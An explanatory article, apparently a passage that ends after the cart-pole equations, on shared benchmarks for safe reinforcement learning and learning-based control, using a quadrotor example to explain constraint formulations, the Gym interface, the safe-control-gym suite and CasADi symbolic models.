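# Shared benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning and learning-based control

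## The problem that control theory and reinforcement learning share

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a physical system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, by measuring its condition and correcting it. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which commands earn the most reward. Both produce a rule that turns measurements of a system into the next command. Control engineers call this rule a controller, and RL researchers call it a policy.

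The two fields share a root in dynamic programming, which computes good decisions by working backwards from their long-run consequences. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard et al., 2026) describes how the fields then separated. Adaptive control emerged in the 1960s, when engineers needed aircraft and factory controllers that adjusted to changing conditions. RL emerged from work on neural networks in the 1980s.

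Control theory and reinforcement learning have recently moved closer together again. Both fields now publish methods that let a robot learn without breaking its safety limits. It is hard to tell which methods work better, and what they sacrifice to do so, because the two fields give their methods different information and report different measurements. The usual remedy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and measurements that anyone can use to test any method. What such a benchmark would need here depends on how each field sets up the same task.

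### A drone under a ceiling

Suppose that a small quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, moves only up and down. It has to hover at 1 metre and stay below a ceiling at 2 metres. The ceiling is a safety limit some way below the real roof, so the drone is able to cross it. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, the paper that introduced a benchmark suite of that name from the University of Toronto, include this vehicle as their simplest system and describe its motion in one equation:

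$$\ddot z = \frac{T}{m} - g$$

Here $z$ is the height, $\ddot z$ the upward acceleration, $T$ the total thrust of the propellers, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².

A control engineer starts from that equation. She weighs the drone to get $m$. She takes height and vertical speed together as the state, $x = (z, \dot z)$, and the thrust as the input, $u = T$. Then she writes down a cost that grows with the square of the error:

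$$J = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=0}^{L} (x_i - x^{\text{ref}})^\top Q\, (x_i - x^{\text{ref}}) + \tfrac12 \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} (u_i - u^{\text{ref}})^\top R\, (u_i - u^{\text{ref}})$$

The target state $x^{\text{ref}}$ is a height of 1 metre at zero speed, the target input $u^{\text{ref}}$ is the hovering thrust $mg$, and $L$ is the number of time steps. The weights $Q$ and $R$ set how much an error in height or speed matters relative to a deviation from the hovering thrust. The ceiling becomes the inequality $z - 2 \le 0$.

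She might use model predictive control (MPC) for all of this. At every time step, an MPC controller uses the equation to predict the next stretch of flight and searches for the sequence of thrusts that best meets the objective while keeping every predicted height below the ceiling. It applies only the first thrust, then searches again at the next step.

The engineer can also work out a good deal before any flight, without data. A drone rising at 4 m/s through a height of 1.5 metres will coast another $4^2/(2 \times 9.81) \approx 0.82$ metres with its motors off. The ceiling is only 0.5 metres away, so the drone is certain to cross it, and the controller has to brake earlier.

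An RL researcher can connect a learning algorithm to a simulator that contains the equation. The algorithm has no access to the equation and receives only the current state, sends back a thrust, and gets the next state and a reward. Yuan and colleagues use the negative of the engineer's quadratic cost as that reward. Each run from a reset to the end is called an episode, and training takes many of them. The ceiling is often represented by a second number, which is 1 for every step above 2 metres and 0 otherwise, with a limit on its average total per episode. Early in training the thrusts are close to random, so the drone crosses the ceiling repeatedly before the policy improves. This only takes computing time in a simulator, but it can break the propellers of a real drone.

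### One formulation for both

A review by the same Toronto group puts the two set-ups into one mathematical problem. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe a safe learning control task by three functions. The dynamics give the next state from the current state, the input and a random disturbance $w_k$ such as a gust of wind:

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

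The objective adds up a stage cost $l_k$ over $N$ steps and a terminal cost at the end:

$$J = l_N(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l_k(x_k, u_k)$$

Each limit $j$ has a constraint function $c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, whose value is at or below zero as long as the system respects the limit. For the drone, one such function is $z - 2$ and another is $T - T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the strongest thrust the motors can give. Brunke and colleagues also count stability as a safety requirement, which means roughly that the state stays near a target or returns to it.

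Any of the three functions may be partly unknown, so they split each into a nominal part that the designer holds in advance and a remainder to learn from data. For the dynamics,

$$f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k) = \bar f_k(x_k, u_k) + \hat f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

The remainder can include the effect of an error in the drone's mass. Suppose the true mass is 1 kg, but the engineer uses 1.5 kg. Over a time step $\Delta t$, her model adds $\Delta t\,(T/1.5 - g)$ to the vertical speed, while the real drone gains $\Delta t\,(T - g)$. The difference, $\hat f = \Delta t \cdot T/3$, is missing from her model. She expects the drone to hover at a thrust of 14.7 newtons, but at that thrust the real drone accelerates upwards at 4.9 m/s² and, without correction, reaches the ceiling from its hovering height in about 0.64 seconds.

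Brunke and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of error with a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They gave an MPC controller a mass and a moment of inertia that were 50% too high, and the drone quickly broke a position limit. A second controller, which used a statistical model to estimate the dynamics its model missed from flight data, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, kept the drone within the limit.

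With these pieces a method, from either field, is a map from prior knowledge and data to a controller:

$$\text{SLC}: (\mathcal P, \mathcal D) \mapsto \pi_k, \qquad \mathcal P = \{\bar f, \bar c, \bar J\}$$

SLC stands for safe learning control, and the data set $\mathcal D$ holds recorded states, inputs, constraint values and costs. The engineer in the example has a full $\mathcal P$ and hardly any $\mathcal D$, while the RL researcher has the reverse. Much of the research since then falls between these two cases, and part of the field cannot use a benchmark that supplies only $\mathcal P$ or only $\mathcal D$.

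*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) still uses nearly the same formulation, but adds a measurement equation that matters for real robots, $y_k = h(x_k, v_k)$, where $v_k$ is sensor noise. The 2021 version assumes that the controller receives the state itself, perhaps with some noise, and leaves out the problem of estimating the state from, say, a camera image.

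### Three levels of safety

"Safe" can mean several things in this literature, and Brunke and colleagues sort the meanings into three levels. The strictest, Level III, consists of hard constraints. The system satisfies

$$c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0$$

at every time step and for every limit, whatever the disturbance does within its assumed range.

Level II asks for the same inequality with a probability of at least $p^j$:

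$$\Pr\big(c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p^j$$

This probability applies to each time step separately, so the probability of satisfying the constraint for a whole flight can be much lower. If a drone stays below the ceiling with probability 0.99 at each of 250 steps, and the steps are independent, it completes the flight without a crossing only about 8% of the time. Real violations tend to cluster, so the true figure would usually be higher, but a per-step probability still has to be converted to give a per-flight one.

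At Level I the design only encourages the system to respect its limits. One way is to permit a violation of size $\epsilon_j \ge 0$, so that $c_k^j \le \epsilon_j$, and to add a penalty to the objective that vanishes only when every $\epsilon_j$ is zero. The other way is to bound the expected total over an episode:

$$J_{c^j} = \mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k)\right] \le d_j$$

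This bound is the core of the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard formulation in safe RL. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the constrained version by adding cost functions $C_i$, each with a bound $d_i$. The task is then

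$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C_i(x_t, u_t)\right] \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The costs should be non-negative. If one summed $z - 2$ directly, the negative values from a long hover well below the ceiling would offset the positive values from a later excursion above it.

The same controller can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another. Suppose a drone policy stays below the ceiling in nine flights out of ten and spends steps 101 to 150 above it in the tenth. With a cost of 1 for each step above the ceiling and no discounting, the expected total cost is 5, so the policy meets a bound of $d = 5$. At step 120 the drone is below the ceiling with probability 0.9, which satisfies Level II at $p = 0.9$ but not at $p = 0.95$. The policy fails Level III.

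The CMDP bound still limits how often violations occur. By Markov's inequality, a policy with an expected total of at most $d$ spends 50 or more steps above the ceiling in at most a fraction $d/50$ of its flights. For $d = 5$, that is one in ten, as in the example. If $d$ is 0.01, at most one flight in a hundred contains any violation. At $d = 0$ with non-negative costs, violations have probability zero, and the bound becomes almost as strict as a hard constraint. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims for this by setting the threshold to zero for all the algorithms it compares. Gu and colleagues warn that a bound at or below zero can ruin the reward. Training may also fail to produce a policy that meets the bound. Looser budgets on expected total cost remain common. According to *CRAX* (2026), a safe RL benchmark, bounding the expected discounted sum is still the most common experimental setting.

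### Translating the vocabulary

Much of the distance between the fields is a matter of words and signs.

| Meaning | Control theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that picks the command | controller, $u = \pi(x)$ | policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Condition of the system | state $x$ | state $s$ |
| Command | input $u$ | action $a$ |
| How the system evolves | model, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$ | transition probability, $p(s' \mid s, a)$ |
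| Score at one step | stage cost $l_k$, to minimise | reward $r_k$, to maximise, with $l_k = -\gamma^k r_k$ |
| Long-run score from a state | cost-to-go | value function (the negative of cost-to-go) |
| Safety limit | constraint, $c(x, u) \le 0$ | cost signal with a threshold $d$ |

Schoellig and colleagues point out that the two descriptions of the dynamics are equivalent. If the drone's next state is $f(x, u)$ plus a random gust, the transition probability is the distribution of the gust, shifted to centre on $f(x, u)$. The word "cost" is the most likely to cause confusion. In control, it means the task objective, such as the distance from the hovering height. In safe RL, the task objective is the reward, and cost is a separate record of unsafe behaviour. A column headed "cost" can therefore be read as a measure of either task performance or unsafe behaviour.

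Even when the two fields' terms are matched, their tasks often have different goals. In control, the aim is usually to reach a target state where the cost is zero and stay there. RL tasks often have no such state. Vernade and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a common RL test in which a simulated two-legged runner has to run as far as it can in a fixed time, with no reference path to follow.

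Discounting also has consequences. Control engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and never increases as the controlled system moves. For linear dynamics with a quadratic cost, and without disturbances, the optimal cost-to-go $J^\star$ is itself such a function, because it falls at each step by exactly the stage cost:

$$J^\star(x_{k+1}) - J^\star(x_k) = -\big(x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k\big) \le 0$$

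The best controller for this problem is therefore also stable. But this proof holds only for an undiscounted sum. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the same recursion gives $J^\star(x_{k+1}) = (J^\star(x_k) - \text{stage cost})/\gamma$, which can be larger than $J^\star(x_k)$ when the stage cost is small. An optimal discounted policy may still be stable, but this proof no longer applies.

### What each field assumes and what it can promise

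The guarantees of control theory depend on assumptions about the system. Adaptive control assumes that the designer knows the form of the equations but not some of the parameters, like the drone's mass, which the controller estimates during operation. Brunke and colleagues note that the estimates need not converge to the true values even when the system is stable. Robust control assumes a known bound on everything the model leaves out and looks for one fixed controller that works for every case within that bound. It is largely limited to linear systems.

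Robust MPC adds limits on states and inputs. In its common form, the designer calculates how far the real system can stray from the predicted one and tightens the constraints by that margin. If the drone's height can differ from the prediction by 0.2 metres, the controller plans as if the 2-metre ceiling were at 1.8 metres. If the designer cautiously assumes an error of 0.9 metres, the planning ceiling drops to 1.1 metres, barely above the hovering height, and with an assumed error of more than a metre the task has no solution. Too small an error bound is worse, because the guarantee then doesn't apply to the real drone. Brunke and colleagues list checking such assumptions before a robot starts to operate as one of the field's open challenges.

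RL assumes much less than control theory. It generally needs a reward and a definition of states and actions. The dynamics can be complicated or unknown, so RL suits tasks that nobody can model well. Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free RL, which learns no model of the dynamics, as "none intrinsic". They also describe it as data hungry. An RL algorithm has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and in a safety problem some of those actions are dangerous. Researchers can add guarantees, for instance with a safety filter that changes an unsafe command as little as possible before it reaches the motors. But most such filters need a model, which brings back the assumptions of control theory.

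Neither approach is better in general. One controller may have a Level III proof that relies on a doubtful disturbance bound, while another has no proof but few observed violations. These are different kinds of evidence, and the only way to compare them is to run both controllers on the same system, including under conditions that break the assumptions.

### How researchers had been testing

In 2021 hardly anyone could do that. Brunke and colleagues sorted the recent literature into three families and looked at how researchers had tested the methods in each. Work that learns the unknown part of the dynamics inside a control-theoretic design, usually for Level II or III safety, relied heavily on abstract numerical examples. Work that encourages safety in RL, at Level I, mostly used simulations, often with a physics engine such as MuJoCo, but also commonly with grid worlds, in which an agent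 moves between the squares of a board. Work that certifies a learned controller by adding a separate safety check, again at Level II or III, also used mostly simulations but had the largest share of experiments on real robots.

Because different types of method were tested in different ways, a reader could not tell whether a good result came from the method or from an easy problem. According to the survey, many simulated RL environments also did not represent existing robots, and they were often deterministic, without the variation a robot meets outside the laboratory.

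Readers also could not easily rerun the experiments, because only a minority of the publications came with code. Sharing code was more common in RL, but results there often depended on careful tuning and remained hard to reproduce. Five years later, the situation in control does not look much better. Schoellig and colleagues found open code for 38 of the 182 papers (20.9%) in a decade of invited sessions on learning-based control at a leading control conference. They searched the abstracts for links and GitHub for repositories that refer to the papers, then checked by hand that the repositories existed. This search could miss code released elsewhere, so the real share is probably somewhat higher, but it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

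Brunke and colleagues concluded that the field needed shared environments with simulated physics, simple enough that people would adopt them and realistic enough to represent robots that matter. These two requirements conflict, and the group settled on the quadrotor and the cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole. The suite should also provide measures for comparing methods, such as how much data each one needs. Their own demonstrations suggest that this amount can vary widely. The MPC controller learned from 800 samples, or 80 seconds, of quadrotor flight data, while each RL method trained on more than nine hours of simulated time, though on the cart-pole.

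Existing suites fell furthest short on the remaining requirement, an interface that feels natural to researchers from both fields. Some had constraints and some had disturbances, but none combined a single interface for safe RL and learning-based control with access to the designer's prior knowledge of the system. In the formulation above, they provided $\mathcal D$ but kept $\mathcal P$ inside the simulator.

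## What the environment tells the controller

RL software packages a simulated system and its task as an environment. The environment accepts a few calls and returns a few values, and a controller learns about the system only through them. Most RL environments follow the interface of Gym, which OpenAI released in 2016 and the Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium. The interface suits learning by trial and error, but it gives a control engineer very little information about the system.

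### One episode, call by call

Take the drone from before, with a mass of 1 kg, a target height of 1 metre and a ceiling at 2 metres. The controller sends a new thrust 50 times a second, and an episode lasts 5 seconds, or 250 steps. In Python the episode looks like this:

```python
obs, info = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = controller(obs)
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
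    done = terminated or truncated
```

`reset` places the drone at its starting point, say at rest 0.2 metres above the ground. It returns an observation, here the height and vertical speed (0.2, 0), and a dictionary called `info`. The controller uses the observation to compute an action, say a thrust of 12 newtons. `step` then applies that thrust for 0.02 seconds of simulated time and returns five values. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a documentation page for the driving simulator MetaDrive, lists these five as the standard set.

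The new observation is (0.2004, 0.044), because the drone has accelerated upwards at 12 − 9.81 = 2.19 m/s². The reward is a single number, about −0.34 if it is the negative quadratic cost with weights of 1 on height and 0.01 on thrust. The flag `terminated` is true if the drone has reached an end state such as a crash, and `truncated` is true if time has run out. The designer can put anything else into `info`.

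The two flags matter because a learning algorithm should handle a crash and a time limit differently. It usually estimates the value of a state as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. After a crash it drops the second term, because nothing follows. At the time limit the drone could have kept hovering, so the second term should stay. If each step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, endless hovering is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a crash will train its estimate for the last step towards 1 instead of 100.

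### What a model-based method is missing

An MPC controller cannot predict from these values alone what 12 newtons would do at another height. To plan, it needs the equation of motion, the cost formula, the target and the ceiling. A standard environment keeps the equation inside the physics engine and returns the cost as a number, without its formula. The ceiling appears, if at all, only as a penalty or a sudden end to the episode.

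The engineer can't easily use the environment itself as her model, because every `step` moves the episode forward and the standard interface has no call to rewind it or put the drone in a chosen state. She could work around this by running a second copy of the simulator, but it would be slow. An optimiser needs to calculate how the next state changes with each state variable and each input, and a simulator that returns only numbers has to be run once for every small change. A quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has six state variables and two inputs, so describing its motion around a single point takes nine one-step runs, including one with nothing changed. Yuan and colleagues measured their quadrotor simulation at about nine times real time on a laptop, which allows roughly nine steps between two commands at 50 Hz. An MPC controller that plans over 20 steps needs such a description at 20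 points, or 180 runs.

The equations are rarely secret, so a researcher can usually copy them from the source code or a textbook. But then every paper has its own copy, with its own parameters and mistakes, so two papers that name the same system may report results for different models.

The missing information also affects which methods people choose. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested safety filters on Safety-Gymnasium, a large safe RL suite whose tasks return more than 40 observation values but no information about the dynamics. The paper gives this as a reason for learning the filter from simulated experience without a model. It did use one piece of prior knowledge, that the suite's wheeled robot is safe once it has stopped. The researchers supplied that fact themselves because the interface has no way to provide it.

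Gymnasium has since moved a little towards planning methods. The Farama Foundation's major release announcement, *Gymnasium v1.0*, describes a new type of environment called `FuncEnv`, which exposes its transition, observation and reward as separate functions. A planner can call the transition function from any state, which removes the rewinding problem for environments written in this form. Someone still has to write them that way, and the three functions named in the announcement do not include a constraint function.

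### What safe-control-gym adds

Yuan and colleagues kept the Gym loop and put the missing information into its dictionaries. Every reset returns the first addition, `reset_info`. It contains the prior equations of motion, the quadratic cost and any constraints as symbolic expressions that software can differentiate. It also contains the initial state and the references for state and input. For the drone, it would hold $T/m - g$ with the designer's value of $m$, the formula for $J$, the expression $z - 2$, the starting state (0.2, 0), the target state (1, 0) and the hovering thrust of 9.81 newtons.

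The second addition is the current value of each constraint, which `info` includes at every step. After the first step of the example, that value is 0.2004 − 2, or about −1.80, so the drone has 1.80 metres to spare.

An RL algorithm that wasn't designed to use these additions can conveniently ignore them and run as usual. But suites put safety information in different places, which affects what happens with an ordinary RL library. Like safe-control-gym, MetaDrive keeps the five values that `step` normally returns, and it puts its cost signal in `info`. The library runs on either suite without an error, but it trains a policy that ignores the safety data. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, `step` returns six values, with cost as the third, so a library that expects five stops with an error until someone writes an adapter. The error is a nuisance, but in a safety benchmark it is probably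 better than training a policy without the safety data.

The third addition is a configuration file in YAML, a plain text format for settings. It sets the reward, the control frequency, the frequency of the physics simulation, the constraints and the disturbances. In the paper's cart-pole example, the controller acts at 50 Hz and the physics runs at 1,000 Hz, so the simulator takes 20 steps for each command. The cart has to stay within 1 metre of the centre and move slower than 0.2 m/s. The pole has to stay within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of upright and rotate slower than 0.05 radians per second. The file also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the observations.

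Even if the pole is perfectly still, the noisy reading of its angular speed will exceed the 0.05 limit in one direction or the other about 32% of the time. A controller that checks its own readings against the limit would register false violations that often. Anyone who reports violations from such an experiment has to say whether they counted them using the true state or the noisy one. A reader who has the file can at least spot the problem.

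A configuration file doesn't fix the version of the code, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safe-control-gym* lists a separate frozen release for each of the group's two papers. The repository's examples load one file for the task and another for the algorithm, which suits comparisons because a user can change the algorithm and keep the task. The LQR and PPO examples (two methods explained below) keep their task files in separate folders, so anyone comparing them should check that the two files agree.

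### The repository since 2022

Yuan and colleagues published version 1.0.0 of the suite on 21 October 2024. The suite now uses Gymnasium instead of Gym and includes a quadrotor that flies in three dimensions, while the paper had only vertical and planar ones. It also has an optional link to acados, a fast solver for MPC problems. The basic design is the same as in the paper.

The project is small but still active. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 435 commits from 17 contributors and 712 GitHub stars in spring 2025. A GitHub listing shows an update on 29 April 2026. The dependency list looks dated, since it specifies Gymnasium 0.28 and version 1.3.0 came out on 22 April 2026, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

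### Two tasks and two rewards

Every system in the suite has two tasks. In stabilisation, the controller must bring the system to an equilibrium (a state and input at which the state stays constant) and hold it there. In trajectory tracking, the target follows a circle, sine wave, square or lemniscate (figure of eight), and the suite generates a reference state and input for every time step.

In tracking tasks, the right action depends on the target's position as well as the drone's, so Yuan and colleagues add the target's current position to the RL policy's observations. An MPC controller still gets more information, because its references include the target's upcoming positions. On a figure of eight, for example, the target passes through the crossing point twice per lap in different directions, and the RL policy has to infer the direction from the drone's own motion.

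Both tasks use the quadratic cost from the engineer's set-up. Let $q$ be its weight on height and $r$ its weight on thrust, and put no weight on speed. If the controller can adjust the thrust continuously, the best correction to the hovering thrust is

$$\delta T = -\sqrt{q/r}\,(z - 1) - \sqrt{2m\sqrt{q/r}}\;\dot z.$$

With $q = 1$, $r = 0.01$ and a mass of 1 kg, a resting drone that is half a metre too low gets an extra 5 newtons of thrust. With $r = 0.25$, it gets an extra 1 newton and climbs more gently.

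Only the ratio of the weights appears in the formula, so multiplying both by ten leaves the control engineer's solution unchanged. But it also makes the RL reward ten times larger, which can change what an algorithm learns. Soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the suite's RL baselines, adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward. Unless someone rescales the bonus too, larger rewards make the trained policy less random.

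Another problem with using the negative quadratic cost in RL is that a short episode can score better than a long one, because every step away from the target subtracts something. A mediocre policy that hovers 0.3 metres off target loses 0.045 per step and collects about −11 over 250 steps. A policy that crashes after ten steps at a loss of 0.5 each collects −5. If a crash ends the episode without a further penalty, training may favour crashing before the policy has learned to hover well.

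For the cart-pole, the suite also offers the traditional RL reward, a constant (usually 1) for every step in which the pole is upright. The episode ends when the pole leans too far, so a longer episode always earns more reward. But a policy that swings the pole back and forth inside the limit earns the same 250 points as one that holds it still. Yuan and colleagues say that different objectives partly explain why their RL policies moved the cart-pole so differently from the control methods. Scoring every method with the quadratic cost removes the difference in objectives, but some of the control methods were designed for that objective.

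### What each method needs

The suite's baselines need different information from the environment. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) approximates the dynamics by a linear system around the target and computes one fixed feedback rule from $Q$ and $R$, like the rule above. It ignores constraints. MPC needs the dynamics, the task objective and the constraints. GP-MPC also uses recorded flights to correct the prior equations, with a statistical model called a Gaussian process. Most safety filters need the dynamics and constraints but no task objective, since another controller proposes the input. SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the other RL baseline, train a neural network using only rewards. Constrained RL also uses a cost signal and a threshold.

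| Method | Needs at the start | Needs at every step | Runs on the plain Gym loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | dynamics, $Q$ and $R$, references | state | no |
| MPC | dynamics, cost formula, constraints, references | state | no |
| GP-MPC | as MPC, plus assumptions about the missing part and the noise | state, and a record of past states and inputs | no |
| Safety filter | dynamics and constraints | state and a proposed input | only in model-free versions |
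| PPO, SAC | ranges of observations and actions | observation, reward, end flags | yes |
| Constrained RL | as PPO, plus a cost threshold | as PPO, plus a cost signal | once someone adds a cost |

The "no" entries for the dynamics are slightly too strong. In the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, a known nominal model is optional for every family of methods that learns the dynamics. An engineer could run the plain loop with varied thrusts, record the states, fit a linear model by least squares and use it to build an LQR or MPC controller. The overview also includes data-driven predictive control, which skips the fitted model and predicts directly from recorded inputs and outputs. This mainly requires a recording that is varied enough. If the thrust never changed during the flight, its effect would be indistinguishable from that of gravity in the data.

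Bayesian optimisation, another family of methods in the overview, needs even less information from the environment. It tunes a few parameters of an existing controller using the total score from each of a small number of episodes. Any Gym environment provides that score once someone has supplied the controller.

A control method can often recover the dynamics from data, with some effort. Recovering the limits is harder, because a controller that receives only a cost signal of 0 or 1 has to cross a limit to learn where it is. A designer can also supply a constraint formula easily. If a suite could add only one thing to the plain Gym loop, the constraint formula would be a better candidate than the equations of motion.

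### What the main suites offer

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-control-gym with three older suites. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds tests for unsafe behaviour in small board-like worlds. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, simple robots navigate around hazards. Google's realworldrl-suite adds constraints and perturbations to standard simulated control tasks.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, rebuilt it on current software and added robots, camera-based tasks, multi-robot tasks and a library of 16 safe RL algorithms. The original depends on a software link to its physics engine that stopped receiving updates after 2021, and the Safety-Gymnasium documentation on Ecosyste.ms dates its last commit to November of that year. *CRAX* adapts several of these tasks to run on graphics processors to make training faster.

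| Suite | Systems | Safety information | Variation and disturbances | Symbolic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | grid worlds | limits on states | changed dynamics, adversaries | no |
| Safety Gym | point, car and four-legged robots | limits on states, as costs | random starts, moving obstacles | no |
| realworldrl-suite | cart-pole to humanoid | limits on states | noise on states and inputs, altered rewards, changed physical parameters | no |
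| safe-control-gym | cart-pole, quadrotors | limits on states and inputs, as formulas and values | noise on states and inputs, external forces, changed physical parameters | yes |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Safety Gym's robots plus ant, racing car, robotic hands and others | cost as a sixth return value | random layouts, moving obstacles | no |
| CRAX | eight bodies, from a point to a humanoid | cost signal | three difficulty levels | no |

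The first four rows come from a comparison that Yuan and colleagues made for a paper about their own suite, so the single "yes" in the last column is to be expected. CRAX also has a comparison table, with columns for safety, graphics-processor support, 3D physics and type of task, but none for prior models. By those criteria, safe-control-gym looks like a slower suite with fewer robots. Both tables are accurate, but each compares the features that researchers in its own field care about.

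### Have the two fields converged?

The clearest endorsement of safe-control-gym comes from a review written outside Toronto, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025, revised 2026). It covers RL methods that rely on a certificate, a function whose behaviour along the system's motion proves stability or safety. Checking a certificate usually means differentiating it along the equations of motion, which is difficult in a suite without symbolic dynamics. Kushwaha and Biron judged safe-control-gym the most suitable environment for these methods because it combines constraints, disturbances, nonlinear models and low-level control tasks.

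The same review is also evidence that few people have adopted safe-control-gym. Kushwaha and Biron could not compare the surveyed methods directly because the papers used different benchmarks, constraints and measures. They urged future authors to use safe-control-gym, which they would have had little reason to do if most authors already used it.

The Toronto group has promoted the suite, and the Dynamic Systems Lab lists a Safe Robot Learning Competition at a robotics conference in 2022 and a workshop on benchmarking and open code at a control conference in 2023. Yet recent papers suggest that researchers still mostly use their own field's tools. CRAX evaluates seven safe RL methods and ordinary PPO, none of which uses a model of the robot. One does borrow a standard feedback controller from control theory to adjust the penalty for unsafe behaviour during training. On the control side, *Verifiable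 Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a learned filter against a model-based one on three textbook systems, including a cart-pole, and specifies all three in an appendix.

Researchers have mixed methods from reinforcement learning and control more than they have mixed the two fields' benchmarks. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with safety filters and three constrained RL baselines on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and three ordinary Gymnasium ones. It had to add its own adversarial disturbance to the environments. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) makes the kind of comparison a shared suite is meant for by running MPC, PPO and SAC on three control problems, tuning all of them with the same software and reporting one cost for each. These few papers can't establish how common such practices are, but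 they fit the review's finding that researchers still measure on different systems.

Part of the reason is probably the complexity of the robots. Somebody has to write and check the symbolic equations for every system in safe-control-gym, which is manageable for a cart-pole and a quadrotor but much harder for a humanoid that keeps making and breaking contact with the ground. RL researchers want the harder robots because learning has the most to offer there. While the need for symbolic equations conflicts with the demand for harder robots, RL benchmarks can include a control idea such as the safety filter only in a form that needs no model.

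The conflict between fast training and a usable model is smaller for a single kind of robot. *Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026), a drone simulator from the group that now includes safe-control-gym's senior author, supplies every physics model in two versions, one that runs on graphics processors for RL and a symbolic one for control. It is a general simulator, not a safety benchmark, but it suggests that a benchmark suite for drones could now offer both speed and a usable model.

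## Giving the controller a symbolic model

A symbolic model stores a system's equations as formulas, so software can calculate exactly how acceleration changes with thrust instead of rerunning a simulator for every small change.

### How CasADi handles an equation

safe-control-gym writes its symbolic expressions in CasADi, an open-source package for numerical optimisation. For the vertical drone, the model takes a few lines of Python:

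```python
import casadi as cs
x = cs.SX.sym("x", 2)          # height and vertical speed
T = cs.SX.sym("T")             # thrust
m = cs.SX.sym("m")             # mass
x_dot = cs.vertcat(x[1], T / m - 9.81)
f = cs.Function("f", [x, T, m], [x_dot])
B = cs.jacobian(x_dot, T)      # the expression (0, 1/m)
```

The line that defines `x_dot` builds a symbolic expression instead of calculating a number. Andersson, Gillis and colleagues (2018) explain in *CasADi* that the software stores this expression as a graph. Each node is a symbol such as $T$, a constant such as 9.81, or an elementary operation such as division. To evaluate the graph, CasADi sorts the nodes so that each comes after the nodes it depends on, then evaluates them in that order.

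CasADi differentiates the graph with the chain rule, using built-in derivatives for each elementary operation. A forward pass through the graph gives the effect of one change in the inputs on all the outputs, and a reverse pass gives the effect of all the inputs on one output. Each pass takes about as much computation as evaluating the original function. For an objective function of 166 variables, a reverse pass gives the whole gradient with roughly the computation of a few evaluations, while changing one variable at a time would take 167 evaluations.

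The derivative is itself a CasADi expression, so CasADi can differentiate it again. Many optimisers use these second derivatives to choose their steps. CasADi can also turn an expression into C code that allocates no memory while it runs, which makes the code suitable for a robot's onboard computer.

The mass in the example is an argument of the function, so a user can change it without rewriting the model. The group behind safe-control-gym follows the same practice in its newer drone models, which are documented on utiasDSL's *Symbolic Models (CasADi)* page. The group also checks that each symbolic model gives the same numbers as the ordinary code. The fullest version has 23 state variables, compared with two for the vertical drone. The 23 include four rotor speeds and six variables for disturbance forces and torques.

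### Three small systems

The planar quadrotor moves sideways as well as up and down, and it tilts to do so. Its state consists of the horizontal position $x$, the height $z$, the pitch angle $\theta$ and their rates of change. Its inputs are the thrusts $T_1$ and $T_2$ of the two propeller pairs:

$$\ddot x = \frac{\sin\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m}, \qquad \ddot z = \frac{\cos\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m} - g, \qquad \ddot\theta = \frac{(T_2-T_1)\,d}{I_{yy}}$$

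Here $I_{yy}$ is the moment of inertia, and $d$ is the arm length divided by $\sqrt2$.

In the cart-pole, the input is a horizontal force $F$ on a cart of mass $m_c$. The pole has mass $m_p$ and length $2l$, and $\theta$ is its angle from upright. If $M = m_c + m_p$ is the total mass and there is no friction, the equations are

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{M g\sin\theta - \cos\theta\,\big(F + m_p l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta\big)}{l\,\big(\tfrac43 M - m_p\cos^2\theta\big)}, \qquad M\ddot x = F - m_p l\,\big(\ddot\theta\cos\theta - \dot\theta^2\sin\theta\big).$$

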